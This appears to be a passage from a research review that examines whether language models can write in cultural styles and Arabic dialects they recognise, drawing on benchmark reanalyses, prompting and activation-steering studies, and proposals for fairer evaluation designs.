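The true figures are probably higher. Neighbouring dialects share many sentences, and Robinson and colleagues cite a finding that 66% of one dialect classifier's apparent errors were not errors. The program also classified only 71.8% of GPT-5's replies and 75.7% of Gemini's as standard Arabic when the prompt had asked for standard Arabic. Even so, the models still seem to have difficulty choosing the right dialect, and a tendency to avoid dialect altogether can't explain this.

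Some smaller models show a much wider gap. Hala-9B, a model built for Arabic, picked the appropriate reply in 73.3% of dialect dialogues, but its translations into dialect had an average rating of 0.06, meaning they were almost pure standard Arabic. When it wrote its own replies, only 1.6% matched the dialect named in the prompt. These results compare cultural knowledge with dialect writing, so they don't directly measure the gap in style. But they show that a model can do fairly well on dialogues in dialect while writing hardly any dialect itself.

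Training did little to close the gap in smaller models. After Al Kautsar and colleagues trained three of them on dialogues from the benchmark, the share of replies in the right dialect rose from 6.4% to 12.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 4.1% to 7.7% for Qwen3-8B, and from 16.4% to 17.0% for Gemma-2-9B. If these models could already write in the dialects but did not do so by default, training should have helped much more.

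Models don't understand dialect perfectly either. For *DIALECTALARABICMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2025), translators put 3,135 English exam questions into five Arabic dialects and standard Arabic. The 19 open models tested answered the same questions less accurately in the dialects than in standard Arabic, so some failures to write in dialect may have the same cause as failures to understand it.

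The cause of the preference for standard Arabic is still unclear. Models may internally convert dialect into standard Arabic before answering. Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*, tested this by comparing models' activations for the same sentences in standard Arabic and 25 dialects. If standard Arabic dominated, the activations for dialect words should have been drawn towards it, but each of the 26 varieties attracted a roughly equal share, about 1/26. The activations also still held information about which dialect the input was in.

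Sallouh and colleagues conclude that the preference must arise elsewhere, perhaps from the large share of standard Arabic in training data, its settled spelling, or post-training, but they did not test these possibilities. They also mention a 2025 experiment by Elshabrawy and colleagues in which training a model to keep its representations of dialect and standard Arabic further apart improved its dialect writing. Overlap between the varieties may therefore make dialect harder to write even if standard Arabic doesn't dominate.

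### Whether cultural knowledge guides advice

The same question arises when models give advice about how to behave. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, October 2026) presents 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The documented custom is to put the present aside and open it later. Models either chose between two courses of action or wrote their own advice, and two other language models compared the written advice with the custom.

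When the prompt gave the country, all three models chose the documented behaviour more often than they recommended it in their own words. But a model that guesses between two options will be right half the time, which makes the scores for choosing look better than they are. The last column estimates the share of answers each model actually knew, on the assumption that it guessed whenever it did not know:

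| Model | Chose the documented behaviour | Recommended it in writing | Estimated share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.6% | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.7% | 63.2% | 67.4% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 87.3% | 74.5% | 74.6% |

By this estimate, the gap almost disappears for Qwen, is small for Gemma, and reverses for Llama. The estimate is rough, because a model that has no knowledge of a custom may still favour one option over the other. Even so, the difference between choosing and writing is only weak evidence that the models had knowledge they didn't use when writing.

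A further experiment provides much better evidence. Arif and colleagues added a false statement to the prompt, such as that people in Indonesia open gifts immediately. From a sample of 400 situations, they examined those where the model had given good advice when the prompt specified only the country. With the false statement added, Llama gave good advice in only 25.5% of these cases and Gemma in 17.6%. The researchers then left the statement in the prompt but blocked the models from using it while generating their answers. Good advice returned in 88.9% of cases for Llama and 85.7% for Gemma. Blocking the statement helped far less in situations where the models had given poor advice from the start.

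The models therefore still had the knowledge but followed the false statement instead. Small changes in wording could also get them to use what they knew. When the user expressed doubt about the statement, the share of good advice across the whole sample rose from 18.0% to 43.2% for Llama, from 15.2% to 59.5% for Gemma, and from 48.0% to 91.0% for Qwen. This shows that a model can have cultural knowledge without acting on it, and that a better request can change that. This is a special case, though, because users who ask for a slogan don't usually include a false claim about how people write slogans.

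The models' behaviour when no country was stated is closer to the problem with style. By default, their advice fitted English-speaking countries 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often than other countries. Naming the country removed most of this difference, leaving between 6.9 and 8.7 points.

But when the prompt named only the country, just 58.2% to 74.5% of the advice was good. That share rose to between 92.6% and 95.5% when the prompt also described the true custom. The models could clearly write suitable advice once they had the facts, so many of the remaining errors probably came from missing knowledge. The training results support this interpretation, because even after Arif and colleagues trained the models on thousands of good answers, none reached 79% when the prompt gave only the country.

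### Why style may be harder to bring out than a unit

Unlike a unit or a name, style runs through a whole text. A model can switch from Fahrenheit to Celsius by making one decision and converting one number, but to write a Hong Kong slogan it has to choose a tone, a rhythm, a joke and a set of words that all suit one another. If a slogan depended on ten independent choices and a model got each one right 90% of the time, it would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. Real choices depend on one another, but the example shows how a model could know most of what it needs and still usually fail.

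GPT-4o's conversation in Egyptian Arabic shows how a model can return to its default partway through a text. The first three words of its third reply had a dialect rating of 93%, but the model then switched to standard Arabic, and the rest of the reply was rated at 9%. It had followed the request and used the dialect correctly, but did not keep it up for even one short reply. Unlike a unit, which a model only has to choose correctly once, a dialect has to be kept up throughout the text.

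Miao and colleagues also tested expressions that have no single right answer, with less encouraging results than for units. They showed models pictures of clocks and asked them to choose among "morning", "noon", "afternoon", "evening" and "night", which people in different countries use for different times of day. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one cue about the user changed some answers from "evening" to "night" in nine of the ten countries. A second cue moved the boundary between noon and afternoon in seven. The cues affected the model's wording, but mostly in the same direction for all countries, which does not look like adaptation to different cultures.

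Telling the models to infer the user's background first made their answers differ more between countries. The study did not collect answers from people in those countries, so there was no way to tell whether this was an improvement. If a model answers "afternoon" to Americans and "evening" to Brazilians, the difference may reflect real usage, or it may appear only because the prompt implied there should be one. The same risk applies to style. A model told to write in a Hong Kong style may exaggerate what it associates with Hong Kong, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did when it put the city's name in its slogans.

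### Whether a better request is enough

If models can already write in a style, a better request should be enough to make them do it, without new training or new information. This is largely true for units of measurement in big models. In Arabic, a better request can get the strongest models to use dialect, but it works much less well for getting them to use the right dialect.

The Hong Kong experiment counts against the simplest form of the prediction. Every writing prompt named the target region, but only about half of the Hong Kong slogans passed. Reasoning had clearly helped models choose the right units, but it made DeepSeek-V3.2's Hong Kong slogans less successful. If the slogans are poor because models don't use an ability they have, naming the region is not enough to make them use it.

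A more detailed request might draw out a style that models do not produce by default. The instruction that worked for units made the models state the user's background before answering. For slogans, the equivalent would be to have a model first describe how Hong Kong advertisers would approach the product, then write the slogan from that description. The prompt should contain no sample slogans or account of Hong Kong style, because those could supply the knowledge the test is meant to detect. Judges from Hong Kong could then compare the results with slogans from a prompt that only named the city and from one that mentioned no place. If this view is right, the judges should find the slogans from the detailed request much more convincing than those from the other two.

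## The view that measurement creates part of the gap

Qwen2.5-32B scored 83.1% for recognising slogans and 48.9% for writing Hong Kong ones, but the two tests had different prompts, chance levels and markers, so the 34-point difference does not measure how much worse it is at writing. If measurement creates much of the gap, the gap should shrink once both scores are on a common scale. It disappears for film titles but remains large for slogans.

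### How the format of a question changes the score

Critics of cultural benchmarks have shown that a question's format can greatly change a score. Their evidence concerns knowledge and values, not style, and it points in opposite directions.

*MyCulture* (Hew, Low and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,326 questions about Malaysian culture, each in a closed and an open version. One question asks which of four statements about traditional food are true, including that satay comes from Thailand and that rendang is often prepared for festivals. In the closed version, the model picks one of four combinations of statements. In the open version, it lists the true statements itself. All 14 models did worse on the open questions, by 17.3 to 42.7 percentage points.

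Hew and colleagues conclude that closed questions can make models look more competent than they are. Guessing accounts for some of this. A random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, but there are 15 ways to choose one or more statements from four, so a random list is right less than 7% of the time. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) gives a formula for the highest closed score that guessing alone could explain, where K is the number of options:

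highest score from guessing = open score + (1 − open score) × 1/K

The formula assumes that the model knows every answer it got right in the open version and guesses the rest. Hew and colleagues did not make this calculation, but their published scores give the following results with K = 4:

| Model | Open score | Highest closed score from guessing | Actual closed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 53.8% | 67.9% |
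| SEA-LION 70B | 37.9% | 53.4% | 64.2% |
| MaLLaM Small | 19.5% | 39.6% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 2.7% | 27.0% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 19.4% | 39.5% | 36.7% |

Guessing can explain the whole difference for Qwen3 and nearly all of it for Llama, but only about half for GPT-4o. Partial knowledge probably explains much of the rest. In the food question, a model that knows only that satay does not come from Thailand can rule out two of the four combinations, leaving an even chance of guessing right. In the open version, it would still have to judge the other three statements.

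The answer format also changed the models' scores without changing their knowledge of Malaysia. When Hew and colleagues asked for the open answers in a fixed data format, the score of MaLLaM Small, a Malaysian model, rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 37.2% to 2.9% because it did not follow the format.

In the open version, the statements were still in the prompt and the model only had to select the true ones, so this version did not test production either. Changing how models selected answers was therefore enough to lower scores by up to 43 points, more than the difference between Qwen2.5-32B's two slogan scores.

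Closed questions may make models look worse on values. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) had five models answer survey questions as a 52-year-old married man from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States, and compared the answers with real survey results. Some prompts used the original options, some reversed their order, and others asked the model to discuss a statement in its own words. GPT-4o rated the importance of God to a man in Berlin at 6 when 10 meant "very important". When 10 meant "not at all important", it answered 8, equivalent to 3 on the original scale.

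Kabir and colleagues give weak evidence for their conclusion that models match a culture's values better when they can answer freely. With English prompts and the measure that gives partial credit, an open format produced the best match in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and country, but chance alone would produce seven or eight because two of the four formats were open. The average match in English was 66.8% with the original options and 70.3% with the freest format, and the value survey had only ten questions. The Bengali results look unreliable because three of each model's four scores are identical to its English scores for the preceding format, probably through a copying error.

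The open answers also needed interpretation, so GPT-4o converted each one into a survey option, much as a scoring classifier converts a slogan into a label. It was correct on 95.7% of the 200 answers that Kabir and colleagues checked by hand, so its mistakes probably had little effect on the results, but interpreting open answers always adds a second source of error.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) reviews the dispute about closed formats. It cites one study in which models' survey answers became close to random once the researchers corrected for option order, and another that found fairly consistent answers across closed and open questions. It also cites STONIC, a test of models' values in which the median correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text responses was 0.04. Two tests of supposedly the same values in the same model can therefore give almost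 unrelated results, so a weak correlation between a recognition test and a production test is not enough to show that they measure separate abilities.

Rankings of models may be more reliable than their scores. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models on everyday dilemmas with no right answer, and varied the topic, the role the model played, the language and the randomness of its output. The models stayed in much the same order even when their scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale. Khan and Casper (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, question a more basic assumption of survey-based tests, that cultural alignment belongs to the model rather than resulting from the test's design. A gap measured in percentage points may also result from the design of the test.

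### Whether better recognisers write better

Wang and colleagues describe recognition and production as decoupled but do not report a correlation between them. Their published scores are enough to calculate one. Averaging a model's Hong Kong and mainland pass rates gives a single writing score. A model that wrote the same way for both regions would score about 50%. Across the 18 models, the correlation between this score and recognition accuracy is 0.77 for film titles and 0.40 for slogans.

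For titles, models that recognise cultural style better generally also write it better. Part of the correlation comes from Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4b, two small models that did badly at both tasks, but it is still 0.65 without them. The two abilities are therefore unlikely to be completely separate. There are individual exceptions to the correlation, such as Gemma-3-12b, which wrote titles much better than it labelled them.

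For slogans, the correlation falls to 0.28 without SenseChat-5-Cantonese, which was the worst recogniser and nearly the worst writer. A good reason to leave it out is that its published accuracy of 58.6% does not fit its other scores. It recognised every mainland slogan and 16.4% of the Hong Kong ones, which should give about 66% accuracy on the mix of slogans implied by most other models' scores.

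With so few models, these correlations are imprecise. With all 18 models included, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.47 to 0.91 for titles and from −0.08 to 0.73 for slogans, so the slogan results are compatible with anything from no link to a fairly strong one. These intervals are too narrow because they treat the models as independent, when seven of the 18 are Qwen models and two are the same DeepSeek model with thinking switched on and off.

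General capability could produce the correlation for titles without any direct link between recognising and writing, and the published scores can't rule this out. Larger and better-trained models tend to do better at most tasks. If recognition and writing each correlated with general capability at 0.88 and had no other connection, they would correlate with each other at 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.77.

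Memorisation may also have raised both scores. Wang and colleagues collected the titles from Wikipedia and The Movie Database, which the models had probably seen in pretraining, and gave the models each film's English title in both tasks. A model that has memorised "The Sky of Destiny" as the Hong Kong title of *Sleepless in Seattle* can label it correctly and reproduce it on request, even if it has learned nothing about style. They do not report how often models reproduced official titles. Many of the slogans came from the subtitles or soundtracks of video advertisements, so models are less likely to have memorised them. This could be one reason the correlation is weaker for slogans.

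Researchers would need results for each film to separate these explanations. Suppose a model recognises the Hong Kong titles of 70 films out of 100 and writes passing Hong Kong titles for 80. If the two successes are unrelated, it will do both for about 56 films. If it can write a passing title for every film whose title it recognises, it will do both for 70. The totals are the same in both cases, so only the film-by-film results can show whether the two successes are related.

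Libovicky (2026) found a similar problem with survey tests. A model's answers can agree well with people's answers on average, even when the relationships between its answers to different questions do not match those in people's answers.

### Comparing model writing with real texts

Even a perfect imitator would score below 100% on the production test, because the classifiers that score it make mistakes on real texts. Wang and colleagues probably measured the classifiers' accuracy on real texts the classifiers had not seen. If so, a model whose titles were just like official ones should pass about 82.1% of the time, and one whose slogans were just like real ones about 89.7%.

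Four models reached this level for titles. Their averages across the two regions were 82.3% for o4-mini, 83.4% for GPT-4.1, 84.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 85.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking. By this measure, nothing is missing from their titles. No model came close for slogans. The best, Gemma-3-27b, averaged 66.2%, more than 23 points below the classifier's accuracy on real slogans.

The four models probably do not write better titles than professional translators. If each model wrote two titles for each of the 520 test films, chance could move its average by about two points in either direction, so most of these scores do not clearly differ from the score for real titles. The classifier may also pass titles that it should reject. It passed 93.6% of GPT-4.1's Hong Kong titles, perhaps because the model exaggerated the features that the classifier relies on, like the imaginary writer who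 always names the city. The models may also have reproduced official titles they had memorised, which would pass at about the same rate as real ones.

The same classifiers allow recognition and production to be compared on one scale. A model that ignores the region scores about 50% on either task when both regions count equally, and the classifier's accuracy on real texts can serve as the upper limit. The last two rows of the table show how much of that range the average model covered. Wang and colleagues did not publish these shares, which are calculated from their scores.

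| | Film titles | Slogans |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy on real texts | 82% | 90% |
| Models' average recognition, regions weighted equally | 65% | 72% |
| Models' average pass rate, regions weighted equally | 73% | 58% |
| Share of the distance covered in recognition | 47% | 55% |
| Share of the distance covered in production | 71% | 20% |

For titles, the average model did better at writing than at recognising. For slogans, it covered more than half the distance in recognition but only a fifth in writing. Measuring recognition against the human labellers instead lowers the recognition shares to 38% for titles and 50% for slogans, but both conclusions still hold.

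The comparison is still rough, partly because the classifiers were trained on labelled texts and the language models were not. A lenient classifier would make the models' writing look better than it is, so leniency can't explain why the slogans did so badly. If all of Gemma-3-27b's slogans were good, a strict classifier would have to fail about a quarter of them to produce the model's score. That is possible if the classifier treats anything written by a model as unusual, since it was trained only on real slogans.

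### Unequal conditions in the two tests

The recognition and production tests in C4STYLI differed in several other ways, and not all of them favoured recognition.

The recognition prompts described both styles. Wang and colleagues report that the writing prompts had a similar structure but print only the recognition prompts, so it is unclear whether the writing prompts also described the styles. If they did not, the models had help with labelling that they lacked when writing. If they did, a slogan may have passed because the model followed an instruction to use puns or Cantonese, rather than because it knew how Hong Kong advertisers write.

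Only the recognition prompts included labelled examples, but most models labelled texts best without them. Removing the examples would therefore probably raise recognition scores slightly and widen the gap.

The form of the answer could also have affected recognition. Models had to fill in two true-or-false fields, always the mainland first and then Hong Kong, before explaining their choice. Language models often favour an option because of its label or position. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which LLaMA-30B chose A for 34.6% of 1,000 questions and D for only 15.8%, although the right answers were evenly spread. A similar preference may have contributed to Gemma-3-12b labelling nearly every title "mainland". But it can't explain the results in general, because 11 of the 18 models recognised Hong Kong titles better than mainland ones with the fields in the same order.

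The scoring classifiers are a larger source of doubt because they rely on activations from Qwen3-8B, and the shuffling test left it unclear whether those activations capture much about Hong Kong style beyond its vocabulary. The classifiers might fail a slogan that makes a typical Hong Kong joke in standard Chinese and pass a dull one that contains a Cantonese word. They do not seem biased towards Qwen3-8B's own slogans, since these had the lowest average pass rate of all, at about 53%.

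Script may also have affected the scores. In the published examples of model writing, the Hong Kong texts are in traditional characters and the mainland texts are in simplified characters. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they converted the texts to one script before scoring. If they did not, and the classifiers responded to script, the pass rates would be too high. The low scores for slogans suggest that script did not help the classifiers much.

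The mix of slogans in the test set is also puzzling. A model's accuracy depends on how well it recognises each region's slogans and on h, the share of test slogans that come from Hong Kong:

accuracy = h × Hong Kong recall + (1 − h) × mainland recall

GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 81.9%, with a recall of 67.5% for Hong Kong and 92.0% for the mainland. Solving for h, the Hong Kong share of the tested slogans, gives 10.1 / 24.5, or 41%. The scores of 12 of the 18 models give between 40% and 42%. But about 70% of the slogans in the whole benchmark are from Hong Kong (1,976, against 861 from the mainland). A random selection of 550 should therefore contain about 383 Hong Kong slogans, while the share calculated from the published scores gives only about 225.

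A difference this large can't be chance. Either the selection was not random, despite the paper's description, or the published counts or scores contain an error. If the counts are right, about 77% of the slogans left for training were from Hong Kong, which could have biased the slogan classifier towards the Hong Kong label. A balanced classifier would then pass fewer of the models' Hong Kong slogans and more of their mainland ones. The average of the two regions would change less, so this problem affects the comparison between Hong Kong and the mainland more than the overall shortfall.

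### What other designs can and cannot compare

Other studies differ in what they keep constant when they compare a model's knowledge with its output. Some ask the same question in two formats. *Beyond MCQ*, by Bhatti and Alam, turned multiple-choice questions about Arab culture into open ones, and the Igbo study did the same with its own questions. Others keep the task the same but vary whether the prompt specifies a culture. *LLMs and Cultural Values* put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages, with and without an explicit cultural perspective.

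Miao and colleagues came closest to a paired test, because each model received the same conversation when it identified the user's country and when it chose a unit. But the models had different defaults in the two tasks. Without cues, the models that named a country chose the United States most often, while they mostly chose metric units, which Americans do not normally use. Default answers could therefore score well on units but not on countries, so the size of the gap depends partly on which countries were in the test.

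Havaldar and colleagues kept the message roughly constant and varied only its tone, which is the best control for content in any of these studies. However, the models only selected replies and did not write any. The range of replies counted as correct also depended on how much the three raters from each country disagreed. If all three chose reply 2, only that reply would count. If they chose replies 1, 3 and 5, replies 2, 3 and 4 would count, so a model would be marked wrong for agreeing with the rater who chose reply 1.

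The table compares the designs:

| Design | Example | What stays the same | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same texts | Wang and colleagues | Films, products and regions | Choosing a label or composing a text, prompts, chance level, marker |
| Same question | Hew and colleagues, Bhatti and Alam, the Igbo study | The fact in question | Guessing, ruling out options, strictness of marking |
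| Same conversation | Miao and colleagues | The user and the cues | The kind of answer, and how often a default answer is right |
| Culture named or unnamed | Veselovsky and colleagues, *LLMs and Cultural Values* | The question and the form of the answer | How clear the question is, and sometimes its language |
| Selecting or generating | West and colleagues; Arif and colleagues for advice | The situation or source material | Quality of the options, chance level, marker |

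None of these designs is enough by itself. Comparing named and unnamed cultures can show that a model has knowledge it does not use by default, but not how well it recognises a style. Asking the same question in two formats tests knowledge of facts, not style, because an answer about a proverb can be correct in any style. Only the same-texts design in the table tests both recognition and production of style, so it is the best one to improve.

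### A fairer test

A fairer version of the Hong Kong experiment would use pairs of texts in both tasks. To test recognition, researchers would show a model the official Hong Kong and mainland titles of a film in random order and ask which is which. To test production, they would have the model write a title for each place, and readers who know both styles would sort the pair without knowing its source. Guessing would be right half the time in both tasks. The same readers would also sort the official pairs, and their accuracy would set the upper limit for both tasks.

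Suppose the readers sort 90% of the official pairs correctly, the model sorts 80% of them correctly, and the readers sort 70% of the model's own pairs correctly. The model would have covered 30 of the 40 points between guessing (50%) and the human score (90%) in recognition, or 75%, and 20 of the 40 in production, or 50%. The remaining difference would be much better evidence of a recognition-production gap than a comparison of raw scores.

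Sorting alone would not be enough, because readers could easily sort a pair of slogans if one named Hong Kong. They should also see each model's text next to a real one for the same place and choose the one that sounds more like a local writer's work. If they chose the model's text about half the time, it would be as convincing as the real one.

Both tasks should use equally brief prompts, with no examples or descriptions of the two styles. All the texts should be in the same script, and a second round should swap the order of the options. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which swapping the order gave somewhat more reliable results than repeating the same prompt, at the same cost. Balepur et al. (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, recommend scoring methods from education that discourage guessing. Here, models and readers could both be allowed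 to answer "can't tell", with a small penalty for wrong answers.

The films and advertisements should be newer than the models' training data, so that the models can't rely on memory. For slogans, researchers should choose campaigns in which one brand advertised the same product in both places, so that the product doesn't reveal the origin.

The analysis should treat each film or campaign as one case, however many times a model answers questions about it, because repeated answers about one film are not independent evidence. Didenko and colleagues give a standard formula for the loss of information, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per film and ρ is how similar those answers tend to be. With four answers for each of 520 films and a ρ of 0.5, the result is 2.5, so the 2,080 answers would carry about as much information as 832 independent ones.

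Results for each campaign would also show whether the two abilities are linked within a model. If a model wrote convincing slogans mainly for the campaigns whose real slogans it could recognise, general capability could not explain the pattern, because all the results would come from the same model. Some campaigns may be easier in both tasks, so researchers would need to adjust for how well other models and people did on each campaign. If the average model still covered about half the distance in recognition and a fifth in writing under these conditions, measurement could not be the main cause of the gap for slogans.

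## Whether prompting, steering and filtering close the gap

A user can name the target culture in the prompt, a researcher can steer the model's activations, and a model can filter its own drafts. These methods teach the model little, so they mostly test what it can already do. The four accounts of the gap differ on how well these methods should work.

If models can write in a style but do not do so by default, naming the culture in the prompt or steering the model should close most of the gap. If recognition and production are separate abilities, neither method should help much, because the model lacks the knowledge to write in the style, but filtering should still help, because the model can recognise its better drafts. If recognition is shallow, all three methods should mainly add surface cues, so a scoring classifier might pass more texts while readers from the culture noticed no improvement.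 If measurement creates the gap, those readers should already find the model's unaided texts about as convincing as real ones.

### Naming the culture

Naming a country makes models much better at choosing local names and cities, but in open-ended writing it also makes their answers more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues gave five models 24 requests, including a bedtime story, a pirate's letter, a recipe for a local dish and an explanation of photosynthesis. They translated the requests into each language in the study, added a sentence saying where the user lived to half of them, and collected 30 answers to each version. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and measured the similarity between embeddings on a scale where identical texts score 1.

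| Model | Average similarity, country not stated | Average similarity, country stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.333 | 0.359 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.337 | 0.368 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.298 | 0.323 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.301 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.324 |

The increase for GPT-4o is small enough to be due to chance. The other increases are more convincing, but 30 texts that all mention Turkey will be somewhat similar even if they are inventive. The increase was also larger outside English. For Llama 3.1 70B, similarity rose from 0.386 to 0.436 in Turkish, but only from 0.235 to 0.240 in English, where the stated country was the United States.

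In GPT-4o's pairwise comparisons, the answers also became more stereotyped when the prompt stated the country. For Gemma 2 9B, the stereotype score was between 12.5% and 40.3% with the country stated, depending on the language, and never above 1.1% without it. These scores appear to be the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o rated a text as the more stereotypical one, so most pairs must have been ties. GPT-4o also rated the texts as more faithful to the culture in all five languages when the prompt stated the country. Both increases may partly show that the texts now had some cultural content, since a pirate's letter with nothing Turkish in it can neither stereotype Turkey nor represent it well.

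Asking a model to avoid clichés does not reliably stop it from giving similar answers. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash for metaphors about time, death, success, family and freedom. Each prompt named the United States, Japan, China, India, Brazil or no country, and they told the model to avoid "tourist clichés and shallow stereotypes". The model answered each prompt 20 times, for 600 metaphors in all. Of the 20 metaphors for death in India, 17 were about a clay pot that breaks, so that the air inside rejoins the sky. Most of the metaphors for death in China were about a fallen leaf returning to its roots.

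Not every combination of country and topic had this problem. Metaphors for success in India, for example, drew on stepwells, hand-woven cloth and musical training. Chang and colleagues found that metaphors written without a named country were often closest to the American ones, but those for success were closer to Japan's. The study covers one model and has no human metaphors for comparison. Twenty Indian writers might repeat one another to some extent, but it seems very unlikely that 17 of them would choose the same pot.

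Prompting may work better for some parts of a style than for others. *From Style to Cultural Calibration* compares *New York Times* reports about China from 2020 to 2024 with matching articles written by GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Without special prompting, the models reproduced how the newspaper's desks (its departments) differ in the people, places and organisations they mention. Prompting partly recovered the order of the desks from most positive to most negative in tone, but it did not get the models to match the Foreign desk's usual tone.

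In a manual reading, the generated articles looked like plausible journalism but had less specific reporting and less political criticism. This resembles the pattern in recipes and children's stories, where models handled names and single words better than anything that depends on how a whole text fits together. The parallel is loose, because a newspaper's voice is different from a culture's style.

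### Whether stereotyped writing counts as success

The clay pot is a real image from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy. An Indian reader who saw only one of the metaphors might well accept it, but the problem is obvious to a reader who sees all 20, because no culture has only one way to write about death.

A classifier that scores texts one at a time can't detect this repetition. It would count all 17 texts with the clay pot as successes, just as it would pass every slogan by the imaginary writer who always names the city.

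Some stereotypes are a problem even in a single text. The children's stories that Bhatt and colleagues collected could be identified by nationality almost perfectly, so a classifier would have passed nearly all of them. The researchers compared the words that marked each nationality in GPT-4o mini's stories with a published list of stereotypes that people had rated for offensiveness. They found matches for 61 countries. On average, the matching words were offensive for 19 of them, mostly in Africa and West Asia, and neutral or inoffensive for the other 42. Tunisia and Syria had the highest offensiveness ratings.

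Listed stereotypes were only a small part of what made the stories identifiable, making up less than 2% of the marker words even for Australia, which had the highest share. But the result shows that a text can pass as Tunisian because of words that Tunisians would object to. Such a text is not successful production, which requires members of the culture to accept the writing as their own. An inoffensive stereotype may count as a success in a single slogan, but a model that uses it in every slogan has not learned the style.

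### How steering works

Steering changes a model's activations while it writes, without changing the prompt. To make a steering vector for Turkey, Veselovsky and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on many questions with the sentence "I live in Turkey" and on the same questions without it. They recorded the activations at one layer of the model for the last piece of each prompt, averaged them for each group, and subtracted:

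steering vector = average activations with the country stated − average activations without it

Much of what the two groups share, such as the topics of the questions, cancels out. What remains is roughly the effect of mentioning Turkey. As the model wrote each new piece of text, they added this vector to its activations:

new activations = old activations + α × steering vector

α sets the strength of the steering. Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged 5 and 2 with the country stated and 3 and 2 without it. The steering vector would be (2, 0). With α set to 2, the researchers would add 4 to the first activation at every step and leave the second unchanged. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the arithmetic is the same.

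### What steering recovers

Steering helped the model choose local answers, but less than simply stating the country did. For first names, it raised the share of local answers from 60.7% to 73.7%, while stating the country raised it to 90.9%. Steering therefore recovered 13.0 of the 30.2 points, or 43%. The same calculation for all four sets of questions gives:

| Questions about | Local answer chosen with steering | Share of the improvement recovered |
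|---|---|---|
| Cities | 79.7% | 65% |
| First names | 73.7% | 43% |
| Culture, written by OpenAI's o1-preview | 60.6% | 21% |
| Culture, from an existing benchmark | 76.9% | 16% |

Steering worked best on questions about cities and names, and worst on questions about customs. Every question had one American option, so a vector that only pushed the model away from American answers would have raised these scores. It would also have helped most where the American option was easiest to spot, such as in a choice between Chicago and Istanbul.

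Veselovsky and colleagues therefore repeated the test with five options from five countries. Steering raised the share of local answers from 28.6% to 54.2% with Russian prompts, but only from 23.3% to 30.8% with French prompts. When the prompt stated the country, the shares were 91.4% and 86.0%, respectively.

They also built what they call a universal vector by averaging the vectors for every country except the one they were testing. With Russian prompts, it raised the share of local answers to 56.5%, slightly more than Russia's own vector did, but in the other four cases it did worse than the country's own vector. The vector used for Russia was built without Russian examples, so any knowledge of Russia in the answers must already have been in the model. That supports the view that models have cultural knowledge they do not use by default. However, if the model had mostly been choosing American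 options, pushing it away from those could still explain part of the gain.

In open-ended writing, steering seemed to avoid some of the drawbacks of naming the country in the prompt. In all five languages, Gemma 2 9B's answers varied more with steering than when the prompt named the country. GPT-4o rated the steered answers less stereotypical in every language except French and more faithful in every language except Turkish. But the margins of error are wide, and they overlap in all but two of these ten comparisons. The exceptions are the stereotype score in English, which was 15.6% with steering and 40.3% with the country named, and the faithfulness score in Bengali, which was 45.6% with steering and 18.3% with the country named.

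Some of the published examples are also less faithful than these scores suggest, because the vectors moved the model towards the right part of the world but not always to the right country. When the researchers asked in English for a traditional dance, the French vector produced the cancan and the American one the square dance. But the Turkish vector produced the dabke, which the output described as a dance of Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine, and the Bangladeshi vector produced a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in southern India.

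### Better and worse steering vectors

A more selective vector may do better than a prompt. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. One feature responded to olives and olive oil, for example, and many countries shared a feature for tea. The researchers kept the features most informative about which country a statement concerned. They then calculated how much more active these features were for each country than for the others, and converted the result into a steering vector for that country.

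They compared steered answers with answers to prompts that stated the user's country, using the same kind of creative requests as Veselovsky and colleagues. On Gemma 2 9B, two language-model judges preferred the steered answer for faithfulness in 48% of comparisons and the prompted one in 24%. For rarity, which meant using less common cultural ideas, the figures were 53% and 17%. Steering also improved answers when the prompt already stated the country.

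These results suggest that recognition and production are not strictly separate, because the features that best identified a country also improved writing about it. But olives and tea are content rather than style, and the judges did not rate style separately. No people from the countries judged the answers, and a language model may score an answer higher for mentioning an unusual dish, whether or not anyone there eats it.

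How well a vector works depends heavily on the examples used to build it. Veselovsky and colleagues also built vectors by subtracting activations for English questions from those for the same questions in another language. In their published scores, these vectors give an average gain of about 8 percentage points, compared with about 16 for vectors built by stating the country. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) reports similarly weak results for cultural knowledge. Its language vectors had different effects from random ones, but results improved a great deal for some languages and got worse for others. Steering a model towards a language apparently does not reliably move it towards that language's culture.

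*YaPO* (2026) argues that simple averages of activations are too crude to capture subtle differences between cultures with a common language, and trains a sparse vector instead. This matters for Hong Kong and the mainland, which share much of their written language, although *YaPO*'s tests concern values and norms more than style. C4STYLI's film titles would suit a test of either method, because each film has one title from each place. Subtracting the activations for one title from those for the other would cancel out most of the content.

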